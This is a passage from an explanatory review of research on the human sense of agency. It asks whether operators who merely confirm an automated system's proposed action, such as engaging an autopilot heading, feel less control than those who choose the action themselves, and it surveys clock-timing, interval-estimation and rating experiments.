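# Reduced sense of agency when people confirm automated actions

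## What is the sense of agency, and how do researchers measure it?

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it mostly with simple actions, such as pressing a key that produces a tone. It also matters for automated systems, because their operators may do very little themselves. Suppose software at a city's waterworks detects a pressure surge in a water main, selects a valve to close, prepares the command and displays it beside a button marked "engage". An operator reads the proposal and presses the button. The valve closes and the surge passes, but a hospital further down the line loses its water.

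The question of whether the operator "did that" can mean at least four things. It may concern actual control, meaning what the operator could bring about or prevent. The operator had some control because the press decided whether the valve closed, but the screen offered no other valve, and the operator could realistically refuse only with enough time and information to justify it. The question may also concern felt agency, the operator's experience of having controlled the closing, which can be wrong in either direction. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes the "placebo buttons" at pedestrian crossings in New York, most of which do nothing because timers change the lights, though most people who press them never notice. Similarly, if the waterworks software closed its valves after ten seconds whatever the operator did, the operator might still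 feel in control after pressing "engage". The worry about confirming is the opposite, that the operator hardly feels in control even though the press does close the valve.

Felt responsibility is how far a person regards themselves as answerable for what happened. A shift manager asleep at home may feel answerable for the hospital losing its water without any sense of having closed a valve. Blameworthiness is whether the operator deserves blame, and the operator's feelings do not settle that. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, an encyclopedia entry by one of the field's founders, points out that a court's verdict can contradict the defendant's own experience of what they did. Courts also sometimes convict people who do not deserve blame, so a verdict does not settle blameworthiness either.

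Researchers do not always separate the sense of agency from the feeling of responsibility. Haggard distinguishes the facts of agency from the experience of it, but illustrates a missing experience with someone who "fails to feel responsible for the outcome". Coyle, Moore and colleagues likewise include responsibility for the consequences in their definition of the experience in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. Combining the two does little harm when the consequence is a beep, but more when a hospital loses its water supply, because an operator might well say that the software caused the outcome and still accept responsibility for it.

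### Feeling and judgement

People seldom notice their sense of agency. Moore calls it a background buzz of control that is present when we act voluntarily. It comes in degrees, so a person can feel more or less in control of a horse or a machine.

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) divides the sense of agency into two levels, a distinction that Synofzik and Vosgerau helped to draw in 2008. In the feeling of agency, a person registers automatically, without concepts or reflection, whether they are the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who performed the action. It draws on the feeling, but also on background knowledge, the setting and social norms.

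The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency can disagree. Moore's example is a person alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. It doesn't feel like their doing, but they conclude that they must have caused it because nobody else was there. Similarly, an operator whose name is in the log will answer yes when a supervisor asks "did you close that valve?", however it felt to press the button. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found a similar split in experiments where a computer acted on people's instructions. An indirect measure showed no feeling of agency over the final outcome, but participants judged that they had caused it when asked directly, provided that the instruction was specific and the outcome meant something to them. A person's answer is therefore a poor guide to the feeling, and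 it would be a mistake to treat evidence about either one as evidence about the other.

### Where the experience comes from

One explanation, the comparator account, places the source of the sense of agency in the system that controls movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the "efference copy", to an internal model of the limb or tool. The model predicts what the person is about to see, hear and feel, and the brain compares this prediction with the signals that actually arrive. If the difference is close to zero, the person experiences the event as their own doing. If it is large, they experience the event as somebody else's doing or as an accident. Haggard traces the idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who used it to explain why the world does not seem to jump each time we move our eyes.

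Some of the evidence comes from a tickling experiment described in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012). A robotic device turned movements of a person's left hand into touches on their right palm. With no delay, the touch barely tickled. People rated it as more ticklish as the experimenters increased the mismatch between prediction and sensation, either by delaying the touch by 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) or by rotating its path.

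The comparator account does not easily explain why people feel that they caused an action. As Haggard notes, a perfect match produces no output, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could create that feeling. The "helping hands" experiment, which Synofzik and colleagues discuss, raises another problem. Participants kept their arms at their sides while a person hidden behind them reached forward, so that the hands appeared where the participants' own would be. When participants heard an instruction before each movement, they reported a good deal of control over the other person's hands. They had sent no command to their own arms, so there was no copy of a command from which to predict the movement.

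The psychologist Daniel Wegner concluded from results like this that people infer their agency after the fact. On his view, people feel that they caused something when the thought came before the act (priority), the act matched the thought (consistency), and nothing else looks like a plausible cause (exclusivity). Synofzik and colleagues object that such an inference would arrive too late to help control movement. Even crickets, which presumably have no concepts to infer with, can tell sounds they make from sounds they only hear. These objections count against Wegner's view as an account of the feeling of agency, but it looks much better as an account of the judgement of agency.

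Most researchers now combine the two. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, and Synofzik and colleagues both propose that the brain weighs several cues to authorship, motor predictions and prior intentions among them, according to how reliable each one is. The idea comes from research on how people perceive objects, where reliability has an exact meaning: it is the inverse of a cue's variance. With two cues whose variances are σ₁² and σ₂², the best weight for cue 1 is

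(1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

so a cue with a quarter of the other's variance gets four fifths of the weight. Motor predictions are usually fast and precise and therefore dominate. Where they are poor or missing, outside cues count for more. People with schizophrenia, whose motor predictions are unreliable, lean more heavily on what they see when they judge their own actions. Moore grants that the theory needs more thorough testing. It has many adjustable parts, and a theory like that can accommodate most results once they are in.

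The accounts differ on the waterworks example. The operator's finger moves as intended and the valve named on the screen closes, so everything happens as predicted. If the sense of agency depended only on a comparator that checks predictions, there would be no reason for the operator to feel less agency than someone who picked the valve. The cue-combination account can explain a weaker sense of agency, because the operator had no intention to close that valve until the software proposed it, and the software is an obvious rival cause. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* goes further and drops the check against predictions altogether, on the ground that a match between what happened and what the person wanted is enough to explain the experience.

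### Asking people

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. After acting, a participant answers yes or no to a question such as "did you do that?", or rates on a numbered scale how much they felt in control or how much they caused the outcome. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of methods for research on prosthetic limbs, gives "This tool obeys my will" as an example of a statement for users to rate.

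In some experiments, participants judge whether a movement is their own. In one that Moore describes, they wore gloves, tapped a finger regularly and watched a slightly delayed video of it. They believed the hand on the screen might at any moment be the experimenter's. It was always their own, yet their answers kept switching between "me" and "not me". In other experiments, participants rate how strongly an action caused an outcome, and their ratings fall as the delay between the two grows.

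Ratings measure the judgement of agency and have the same weaknesses as any considered answer. Participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. They also answer after the outcome, and a good or bad one may affect how they view what they did. Haggard adds that the question can seem bizarre when nobody else could have done the action, which is normal in a laboratory. That objection is much weaker when a machine has chosen the action, because participants could reasonably attribute the action to the machine. But the wording of the question then becomes more of a problem. "How much control did you have?", "how much did you feel you caused this?" and "how responsible do you feel?" are three different questions to the waterworks operator, so researchers who treat the answers as interchangeable no longer know which of these they measured.

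### Timing events on a clock

Researchers can measure the sense of agency indirectly, without asking people about it. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced what became the most widely used indirect measure in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. They asked people to report only the times of events.

The participant watches a small clock face on a screen, with a single hand that goes round once every 2,560 ms. Benjamin Libet had used a clock of this type in the 1980s to study when people become aware of an intention, and researchers still call it the Libet clock. The method takes four blocks of trials:

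1. The participant presses a key whenever they like and nothing follows. They report where the clock hand stood when they pressed.
2. The participant presses the key and a tone follows after a fixed delay. They again report where the hand stood when they pressed.
3. The participant does nothing and the computer plays a tone at an unpredictable moment. They report where the hand stood when they heard it.
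4. The participant presses the key and the tone follows, as in block 2, but now they report when they heard the tone.

Every report has an error, which is the reported time minus the true time. The experimenter averages the errors within each block, typically over 40 trials, and subtracts:

- action binding = mean error in block 2 − mean error in block 1
- outcome binding = mean error in block 3 − mean error in block 4
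- total binding = action binding + outcome binding

Blocks 1 and 3 provide baselines, because people misread the clock even when a press or tone occurs alone. Haggard and colleagues tested nine people with a delay of 250 ms between the press and the tone. On average, participants judged a key press that had no effect to be 6 ms later than it was. When a tone followed, they judged the press to be 21 ms late, a shift of 15 ms towards the tone. They judged a tone heard by itself to be 15 ms late and a tone they had caused to be 31 ms early, a shift of 46 ms towards the press. Participants therefore perceived the action and its effect as closer together in time, which Haggard and colleagues named "intentional binding".

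To test whether the intention to act contributed to the effect, the researchers also produced involuntary movements. They held a magnetic coil over the part of the brain that controls the hand and delivered a pulse, which made the participant's right hand twitch. A tone followed 250 ms later, as before. In another condition, they moved the coil to a spot where the pulse caused no movement and only made an audible click.

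| What came before the tone | Shift in its perceived time | Shift in the tone's perceived time | Implied interval (true: 250 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |
| Click with no movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 249 ms |

The last column shows intervals calculated by applying the two shifts to the true delay, since participants did not estimate intervals themselves. Berberian and colleagues present the key press and twitch results this way. The calculated interval was about a quarter shorter than the true delay after a voluntary press, about a quarter longer after a twitch, and unchanged after only a click.

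Haggard and colleagues considered whether attention could explain the pattern, since an event we attend to seems to happen slightly earlier than one we do not. They put that effect at about 12 ms, which is too small to explain the shifts they saw. The click condition also counts against attention as the explanation, because one event led to another there too, but their perceived times barely shifted. The twitch is a less clean comparison because it differs from a key press in being both involuntary and surprising. The researchers acknowledge that surprise may have made the twitch and the tone seem further apart.

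Nine people is a small sample, and the measurements are noisy. A participant's individual reports of a key press varied around their mean with a standard deviation of roughly 60 ms, four times the 15 ms shift. Averaging 40 reports reduces the uncertainty of a block's mean to about 10 ms (60/√40), still not much less than the shift. The experiment would carry limited weight alone, but *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, including Haggard, 2025) pooled 75 published studies that used the clock. It found a modest effect for action binding and a large one for outcome binding, and both were larger when the action was more voluntary.

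A second experiment in the 2002 paper shows how quickly binding fades as the delay grows. Twelve new participants pressed a key and heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 ms later. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, they placed the tone 97, 35 and 11 ms too early, compared with a tone on its own. When the delays came in random order, they placed the tone too early only at the shortest delay, by 32 ms. So binding, as measured with the clock, depends on the outcome coming soon and when the person expects it, and a valve that takes half a minute to close is far too slow to produce it.

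This experiment also differs from the control room because it compares people who act voluntarily with people whose hands are made to move by a magnet, whereas an operator who presses "engage" acts voluntarily. Binding can be used to study people who approve automated actions only if it varies by degree within voluntary action. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) lists this variation as one of the measure's advantages, and Berberian and colleagues tested for it in a flight simulator with several levels of autopilot.

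### Estimating the interval

The clock is awkward for that kind of work. People cannot watch a clock hand and a cockpit display at once, and four blocks for every condition soon become a long session. Researchers who study automation therefore tend to use interval estimation, which dispenses with the clock:

1. The participant acts, or watches a machine act.
2. An outcome such as a tone follows after a delay, which the experimenter varies at random from trial to trial.
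3. The participant says how long the delay seemed, usually in milliseconds.
4. The experimenter subtracts the true delay from the estimate, averages the differences over many trials, and compares the averages between conditions.

Interval estimation needs only one block per condition, but it cannot show whether the action seemed later or the outcome earlier. Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust than the clock method and recommend it for comparing conditions, not for measuring how much binding occurs in a single condition. It does work over longer delays than the clock method. Berberian and colleagues cite work in which people's estimates showed binding at delays of up to four seconds.

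Suppose, for example, that the true delay is 500 ms. A participant's average estimate is 420 ms after pressing a key to cause the tone and 480 ms after watching a machine cause the same tone. The errors are −80 and −20 ms, a difference of 60 ms.

The 80 ms means little by itself, because people misjudge short intervals for many reasons, and this participant also underestimated the interval by 20 ms when the machine acted. Researchers use the machine's trials as the baseline. Subtracting them leaves 60 ms of extra compression when the participant acted, which researchers take as a sign that the participant felt more agency over the tone. If the same participant then confirmed an action that the machine had chosen, and estimated 450 ms, researchers would usually conclude that confirming preserved some of the feeling of agency but not all of it. They couldn't conclude that exactly half was lost,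 since nobody knows how milliseconds of compression translate into amounts of experience.

Other researchers, including Synofzik and colleagues and Kong (2026) in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, dispute the whole interpretation. They point to evidence that people also perceive the interval between two events as shorter simply because one causes or predicts the other.

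## Do people feel less agency when they only confirm what a machine proposes?

They probably do. The one experiment that clearly tests confirming had only 13 people. Participants felt less like the cause of the outcome when they pressed a button to release an action that a machine had chosen and prepared than when they chose the action themselves. Their estimates of the time between press and outcome also suggested less agency. Many other experiments vary how much a machine prompts or helps people, and most also find that people feel less agency as the machine does more. The exceptions are mainly steering tasks, in which people can accept a lot of help without feeling less in control.

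### The flight simulator experiment

For *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues recruited 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA with no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Each participant watched an aircraft follow a flight path on one screen and operated its autopilot from a touch screen beside it. On every trial, another aircraft appeared in its path, and the software circled it in red. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, dialling it in with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound signalled that the heading was engaged. After a delay, a message announced whether the conflict was resolved.

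The researchers compared four levels of automation, which differed in how many of the steps the machine performed.

| Level | What the machine did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected the conflict | Chose the heading, dialled it in and engaged it |
| 2 | Detected the conflict and chose the heading | Dialled in the heading and engaged it |
| 3 | Detected the conflict, chose the heading and dialled it in | Engaged it with one keypress |
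| 4 | Everything | Watched |

The third level, confirming, matches the waterworks operator's position. The aircraft did not turn until the person pressed the button. The software detected the conflicts at every level, so even the first level was not fully manual, and the experiment can't show what people lose when a machine takes over detection as well.

After each trial, participants estimated the time between the engagement and the message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The researchers told them that the delay could be anywhere from 1 to 2,999 ms, but used only 750, 1,500 and 2,250 ms. Each level had a block of nine trials, three at each delay, and the blocks came in random order. After each block, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the avoiding manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement). The direct evidence about confirming is therefore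 117 interval estimates and 13 ratings, with nine estimates and one rating from each participant.

Interval estimates grew longer and ratings fell from each level to the next, and all of these differences were statistically significant (p < .01). So participants seemed to feel the most agency when they picked a heading themselves, less when they dialled in one the machine had picked, and less still when they only confirmed it. Confirming still produced shorter interval estimates and higher ratings than watching, so pressing the button seems to preserve some sense of agency.

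The pattern was very regular for such a small group. With stable differences between participants set aside, the level of automation accounted for 69% of the remaining variation in interval estimates and 79% in ratings. These percentages describe how consistent the change was, not its size in milliseconds or rating points. The researchers also correlated each participant's estimates with their ratings across the four levels. The average correlation was −0.84, with a standard deviation of only 0.105, so nearly everyone must have shown much the same pattern. Berberian and colleagues take this as support for using time estimates to measure the sense of agency. The support is weaker than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily over four levels tend to correlate strongly, whether or not they reflect the same experience.

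At the first three levels, participants judged the same interval, from a keypress to a message. These levels differed only in what happened before the keypress, so that must be what changed the estimates. The fourth level had no keypress, so participants judged the delay from the green light and sound instead, which makes the comparison between confirming and watching less well controlled.

The fall in the ratings is less surprising than the change in the estimates, because participants who only pressed the button had done less. Berberian and colleagues remark that the ratings matched the facts. The aircraft needed the participant's press at each of the first three levels, but the participant chose which way it turned only at the first. A lower rating at the third level may therefore accurately reflect a smaller contribution, and is not evidence that people underestimate the control they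 have when they confirm.

#### The missing effect at 750 ms

Interval estimates did not differ significantly between the levels at the shortest delay, but they differed strongly at 1,500 and 2,250 ms. This is odd, because binding in the clock experiments faded as the delay grew. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a "window of opportunity" that varies with the task and with the delays people are used to. They compare it to how rats learn to avoid food that makes them ill. The rats learn best when the illness comes after a delay that fits their normal digestion, rather than as soon as possible.

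Automation may simply lengthen the estimates by a fixed proportion. A 10% increase, for example, would be 225 ms at the longest delay but only 75 ms at the shortest, and an experiment with three trials per person could easily miss the smaller increase. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In either case, the evidence that confirming changes people's perception of time comes from outcomes that took well over a second, and it may not apply to a button that works almost at once.

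The simulator study also left out much of what makes approving difficult in practice. The participants were not pilots, no real aircraft depended on them, and each confirmed only nine manoeuvres. Someone who approves hundreds of proposals a week might feel less agency than these participants did because confirming becomes routine, or more because they better understand what each proposal will do.

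### Prompted keypresses and choices made by a computer

Later experiments resemble confirming a machine's proposal but don't fully reproduce it. In the largest, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021, *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*) tested 180 people online in three groups. The first group pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone 1,250 to 2,250 ms later. The second group waited for the computer to alert them to press the key, and could then do so at any time. For the third group, the computer triggered the tone itself. Participants showed how long the delay had seemed by pressing the spacebar once to start the interval and again to end it.

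Participants who acted at will made the interval 29 ms too short on average. Those whom the computer prompted made it 31 ms too long, and those who left the action to the computer made it 84 ms too long. All three averages differed significantly. The prompt shifted the average by 60 ms, about half the difference between acting freely and leaving the action to the computer. This shift is small, at about 3% of a typical delay in the experiment, and the errors had standard deviations of around 400 ms.

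Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The number of letters made a difference only in the prompted group, whose average error rose from 2 ms with two letters to 61 ms with eight. Zanatto and colleagues suggest that the memory task and the keypress competed for the same mental resources. But they had expected the heavier load to weaken the sense of agency whenever participants pressed the key themselves, and it did not do so in those who acted at will. The result is worth following up because people who approve automated actions often have other things to think about, but it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

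A prompted keypress resembles confirming in that the machine goes first, the person responds by pressing a key, and an outcome follows. But the computer in this experiment proposed nothing. Every group had only one action and one possible tone, so the prompt took away some of the participants' initiative but no choice between actions, and they still decided exactly when to press. The waterworks operator has to decide whether to let a particular proposal go ahead. Confirming takes away more than a prompt does, because the machine has already selected the action, but it also leaves the person a reason to consider refusing, which the prompted participants hardly had. These differences could push felt agency in opposite directions, so the 60 ms is a poor guide to how much people lose by confirming.

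Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, removed people's part in an action a little at a time. In their second experiment, 43 students inflated balloons on a screen for money. Once a balloon had started to inflate, the computer kept pumping until the participant pressed the spacebar to stop and keep the earnings. If the balloon burst first, they earned nothing. The four conditions differed only in how the inflation began, and after each balloon participants rated how much they had felt in control of it, on a seven-point scale:

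- When participants chose both the key and the moment to press it, the average rating was 5.12.
- When the computer specified the key, but participants chose the moment, it was 4.58.
- When the computer specified the key and told them to press it within two seconds, failing which the balloon started by itself, it was 4.10.
- When the computer started the balloon without any keypress, it was 3.77.

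The first drop suggests that people can lose some felt agency without losing any control that matters to the outcome. The key that participants pressed made no difference to the balloon, and they had the same power to stop it in every condition, yet they felt less in control when the computer picked the key. Another explanation is that some participants may have worked out how their ratings were supposed to vary, because the researchers had explained the sense of agency to them beforehand and a message announced the type of trial before each balloon. As in the experiment by Zanatto and colleagues, participants were also following an instruction to press a key rather than deciding whether to approve a proposal.

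In Didion and colleagues' second experiment, participants moved a character in a simple game where each move won or lost ten points. In one condition, they pressed an arrow key to tell the computer which way to go. In the other, they pressed the spacebar and the computer picked left or right at random. The computer then spoke the direction aloud and the character moved. Participants generally judged that they had caused the movement only if they had picked the direction themselves. When the computer picked it, they gave low ratings whether the move won or lost points, so the ratings seem to reflect who made the choice rather than how well it turned out.

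The time estimates of the 47 participants whose data the researchers analysed showed binding between the keypress and the spoken command, with no significant difference between the two conditions. So the ratings agree with the flight simulator experiment, but the time estimates do not. The delays may explain this, since none was longer than 700 ms and Berberian and colleagues found no effect at 750 ms either. These participants also pressed the spacebar before the computer had chosen anything, whereas an approver accepts a choice that the machine has already made and displayed.

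### Help with carrying out a person's own choice

A machine can also assist after a person has chosen what to do. Coyle and colleagues studied this with 24 people who chose a target on the left or right of a screen and moved a mouse pointer to it from the centre. When they hit the target, they heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 ms later and estimated the delay. An algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearest target, and the researchers set the strength of this pull to none, mild, medium or high. At the highest setting, the pointer carried on to the target even if the participant stopped moving the mouse.

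The average errors were −17 ms with no assistance, −16 ms with mild, +10 ms with medium and +5 ms with high assistance. Between neighbouring levels, only the difference between mild and medium was significant. Coyle and colleagues had expected the sense of agency to decline gradually, and they interpret the result as a possible tipping point, below which a computer can help without reducing the user's sense of agency. They may be right, but the evidence for a sharp threshold is weak. The test across all four levels only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and random variation could make a gradual decline look like a step. The participants' comments after each block are more informative. They indicated that people noticed even the mild assistance, so it seems that people can be aware of help without feeling less agency.

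In Coyle and colleagues' experiment, participants chose the goal and the computer helped them reach it. Confirming is nearly the reverse, because the machine makes the choice and the person supplies the final press. The experiment shows that assistance can weaken the sense of agency even when it serves a choice the person has made, but it doesn't show how much of that sense an approver loses.

More recent work finds a decline in agency with a different kind of machine. Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm UIs*, studied interfaces made of robotic modules that help users carry out a task. Across three experiments, they compared nine levels of assistance, which differed in how autonomous the system was and how its modules were coordinated. More assistance reduced users' sense of agency, and the difficulty of the task did not alter this effect. How predictable the modules were mattered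 only with the least assistive techniques. An earlier experiment by Jobert, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Robotic Modular Interface Assistance Type on Sense of Agency*, also compared nine levels and found that people felt less agency as the system became more autonomous.

These results make it less likely that the decline is peculiar to one flight simulator. The two studies are not fully independent, though, because Berberian co-authored both papers. The results also concern assistance during a task that a person and a system share, so they support the general trend more than any claim about approving a finished proposal.

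### Why steering gives different results

In some tasks, assistance leaves people feeling as much in control as before, or more so. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked 17 students to guide a moving dot into a square by pressing keys that turned it left or right. In half of the trials, the computer secretly ignored commands that would have turned the dot away when it was already heading roughly towards the square, and only one student noticed. The students then rated how much control they had over the dot. When the dot took 400 or 700 ms to respond, they felt more in control with this assistance than without, even though the computer was discarding nearly half of their commands.

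A statistical model of the results suggested that the assistance affected ratings only by improving performance. Wen and colleagues call this "goal-directed inference", meaning that people see they are achieving their goal and conclude that they must be in control. When the dot responded within 100 ms, the assistance made no difference to the ratings. Wen and colleagues think this is because participants could easily see what each keypress did, so they did not need to judge their control by their performance. But the assistance did not significantly improve performance at that delay either, which would explain the result just as well.

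Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help more finely. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer removed a fixed share of their error without telling them. If it removed a share *a*, then

error shown on the screen = (1 − *a*) × the participant's actual error

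At 90% automation, a joystick error that would have put the cursor 50 pixels off target put it only 5 pixels off. At 100%, the cursor stayed exactly on target whatever the participant did.

In a study by Ueda and colleagues, participants steering a cursor with a joystick felt more in control than they did without assistance only at 33% automation. Felt control did not differ significantly from unassisted steering at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and it was lower at 95% and 100%. Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency increased with automation and began to decline once automation exceeded 90%, but these comparisons suggest that automation up to 90% mostly left felt control unchanged. That is still striking, because at 90% the joystick had only a tenth of its normal influence on the cursor.

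In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (2020), Endo, Fröhner and colleagues had 22 people move a handle to one of three targets while a motor pushed it towards the correct target, pushed it towards a wrong one, or did nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated their agency highest with no push (0.76 on average), lower with a helpful push (0.68) and lowest with a push in the wrong direction (0.56). Endo and colleagues write that participants felt more agency when the machine assisted them appropriately, but this is true only in comparison with a push in the wrong direction, and that difference narrowly missed significance.

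The participants also estimated the delay between their hand reaching the target and a deliberately delayed cursor arriving there. Their estimates were 78 ms too short with the helpful push, 56 ms too short with no push and 47 ms too short with the wrong one. This order would suggest that the sense of agency was strongest with the helpful push, but the direction of the push had no significant overall effect on the estimates. The study provides some evidence that well-directed help does little to reduce the sense of agency, but little evidence that it increases it.

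Several differences between steering and approving could account for these results. A person who is steering acts continuously, sees the effects and makes corrections. Even when a computer removes most of their errors, they still know their goal and are working towards it. An approver acts once, after the machine has selected an action, and may have no way to adjust the result.

People may also judge their control differently when they act continuously than when they press once. Wen and colleagues point out that it is hard to match each of many commands to its own effect, so people who act continuously have more reason to judge their control by how well the task is going. A single press is much easier to match to its outcome, so good results might do less to make people feel in control. This is consistent with the low ratings Didion and colleagues' participants gave even to winning moves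 when the computer had chosen them.

The machine's contribution is also much more visible to an approver, who can read its choice on the screen. Wen and colleagues and Ueda and colleagues did not tell participants about the assistance, so participants could easily take credit for it. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which people felt more in control with assistance even though they knew about it.

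The joystick experiments don't show that approvers will keep their sense of agency as long as a machine does no more than 90% of the work. In those experiments, 90% was the share of a steering error that the computer removed, whereas the levels of automation in the flight simulator depended on which steps the machine performed. In both tasks, how much participants did could also differ from how much they controlled. A participant at 100% automation moved the joystick constantly but controlled nothing, while a participant who confirmed a heading pressed only one key, but the aircraft would not have turned without it.

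Approvals with slow outcomes may fall somewhere between the two kinds of task. If a valve takes half a minute to close, an operator can't easily connect the button press with its effect. By Wen and colleagues' reasoning, the operator might rely more on the outcome, and feel more in control when it is good than when it is bad. None of these experiments tested this, because their longest delay was 2,250 ms.

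## Which part of acting does a person lose by only confirming?

An approver who presses "engage" still makes a voluntary movement, picks the moment and usually gets the result shown on the screen, so the weaker sense of agency must have another cause. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes acting as a chain from intention through action to effect, and examines what happens when a machine takes over some of the links. It also points out that a person can feel they started an action without feeling they controlled it, which may be roughly the approver's position.

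Four explanations have some experimental support. The approver may have had nothing to choose between, may be following someone else's instruction, may be too far removed from the outcome, or may see the machine as another agent that could have caused it. The loss of choice explains the evidence best, at least for self-reports, but it doesn't explain all of it.

### Having something to choose between

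Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, varied the number of options and kept everything else the same. They analysed data from 23 people, who sat at a pad with seven buttons and reported times from a Libet clock. In some blocks participants could press only one button, in others any of three, and in others any of the seven. They always decided when to press, and the same tone always followed 200 ms later. Subtracting the baselines from the average errors gives these shifts:

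| Buttons allowed | Shift of the press towards the tone | Shift of the tone towards the press | Total binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23 ms | −11 ms | 12 ms |
| Three | 6 ms | 24 ms | 30 ms |
| Seven | 47 ms | 20 ms | 67 ms |

Total binding rose with the number of buttons, but only the difference between seven buttons and one was significant. That result came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The difference would have narrowly missed significance in the usual two-tailed test.

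Another problem is that about two fifths of the difference in total binding comes from presses that produced no tone. When a tone followed, participants placed their press 11 to 13 ms too early however many buttons they had. When no tone followed, they placed it 36 ms too early with one button and 58 ms too early with seven. Barlas and Obhi argue that subtracting the baselines removes any influence of the extra mental work of choosing, but here the subtraction seems to have introduced some. The shifts in the tone's perceived time are more convincing, because all three conditions share the same baseline. They suggest that having any choice matters more than having many options.

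Barlas and Obhi did not ask participants how much control they felt. *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018) reports a later experiment that measured both intentional binding and ratings of control while participants either followed an instruction or chose among two, three or four keys. The level of choice affected both measures, whether or not the outcome matched the key.

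Choosing what to do isn't essential for binding. Participants in the original experiment by Haggard and colleagues had only one key to press and still showed binding. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* concludes that having an action in mind and choosing when to perform it is enough. An approver can do both, so if choice is what matters, confirming should weaken the sense of agency without removing it. This fits the results of the flight simulator study, where participants who confirmed a heading seemed to feel more agency than those who only watched.

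But choice can't explain another result from the simulator. Participants who dialled in the machine's heading had no more say over it than those who only engaged it. They differed only in doing more of the work, yet they gave shorter time estimates and higher ratings. Part of what an approver loses may therefore be effort or involvement in carrying out the action, which would be missing even if the approver had thought of the heading first.

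### Finding it easy to choose

Felt agency also depends on how smoothly a person selects an action. Chambon and Haggard showed this in 2012 with a modified version of an experiment by Wenke and colleagues. *From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) describes both experiments. Participants pressed a left or right key to match an arrow. Just before it appeared, another arrow flashed too quickly for them to notice, pointing either the same way or the opposite way. A coloured patch followed each press, and at the end of each block participants rated how much control they had felt over each colour. They felt more control over the colours that appeared when the hidden arrow had matched their press.

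People also responded faster after agreeing arrows, so they might have felt more in control because they noticed they were doing well. Chambon and Haggard tested this by lengthening the delay before the visible arrow, which made participants slower and more error-prone after agreeing arrows. Participants still felt more in control after these arrows, so the feeling seems to arise while a person is selecting the action, before there is any performance or outcome to judge.

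The hidden arrows gave participants no extra control over the colours, so the difference they felt was an illusion. Chambon and colleagues think this illusion is normally useful, because people who know at once what to do tend to get what they want. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* reports that smooth selection has a small but reliable effect on the sense of agency. Showing people feedback that didn't match their movement had a larger effect, which sometimes hid the effect of selection altogether.

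Ease of selection can't explain why confirming weakens the sense of agency. An approver has one obvious button to press, which is about as easy as selection gets. If ease decided the matter, people would feel more agency when they confirm a heading than when they work one out. Ease might explain why some approvals feel different from others. An operator who was already about to close the proposed valve would approve it without hesitation, while one who had a different valve in mind would feel some conflict and perhaps less control afterwards. This is uncertain, because the arrows worked on participants who didn't know about them, whereas an operator can read a proposal and disagree with it.

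### Being told what to do

A proposal also resembles an instruction. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) summarises 2016 experiments by Caspar and colleagues on people acting under orders. On each trial, an experimenter told participants whether to press a key that took money from another participant or gave that person a painful electric shock. In a comparison condition, participants decided for themselves. They earned money for harming the other person in both conditions. In one of the experiments, participants estimated the delay between the keypress and a tone at 367 ms on average when they chose freely and 426 ms under orders. They also felt less responsible under orders, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone.

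*Obedience induces agentic shifts* reports the same lengthening of time estimates when participants gave shocks but never received them. So the effect of orders doesn't depend on participants taking turns as the victim, as they did in the earlier work.

These results show that a person can lose some felt agency over an action even when their own finger performs it normally. They don't establish whether the order itself or the loss of choice causes this, since participants under orders had no say in the action and weren't allowed to refuse. An approver can usually refuse. The 2018 paper includes a condition closer to the approver's situation, in an experiment with 31 participants in the analysis.

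One participant, the "commander", pressed a key that displayed "deliver a shock" or "do not deliver a shock" on another participant's screen. In some blocks the second participant had to comply, and in others they were free to follow or ignore the instruction. Participants rated how responsible they had felt, from 0 to 100%, and the average was 37% when they had to comply and 83% when they could refuse. In the paper's other experiment, people who chose freely with no instruction gave an average of 89%.

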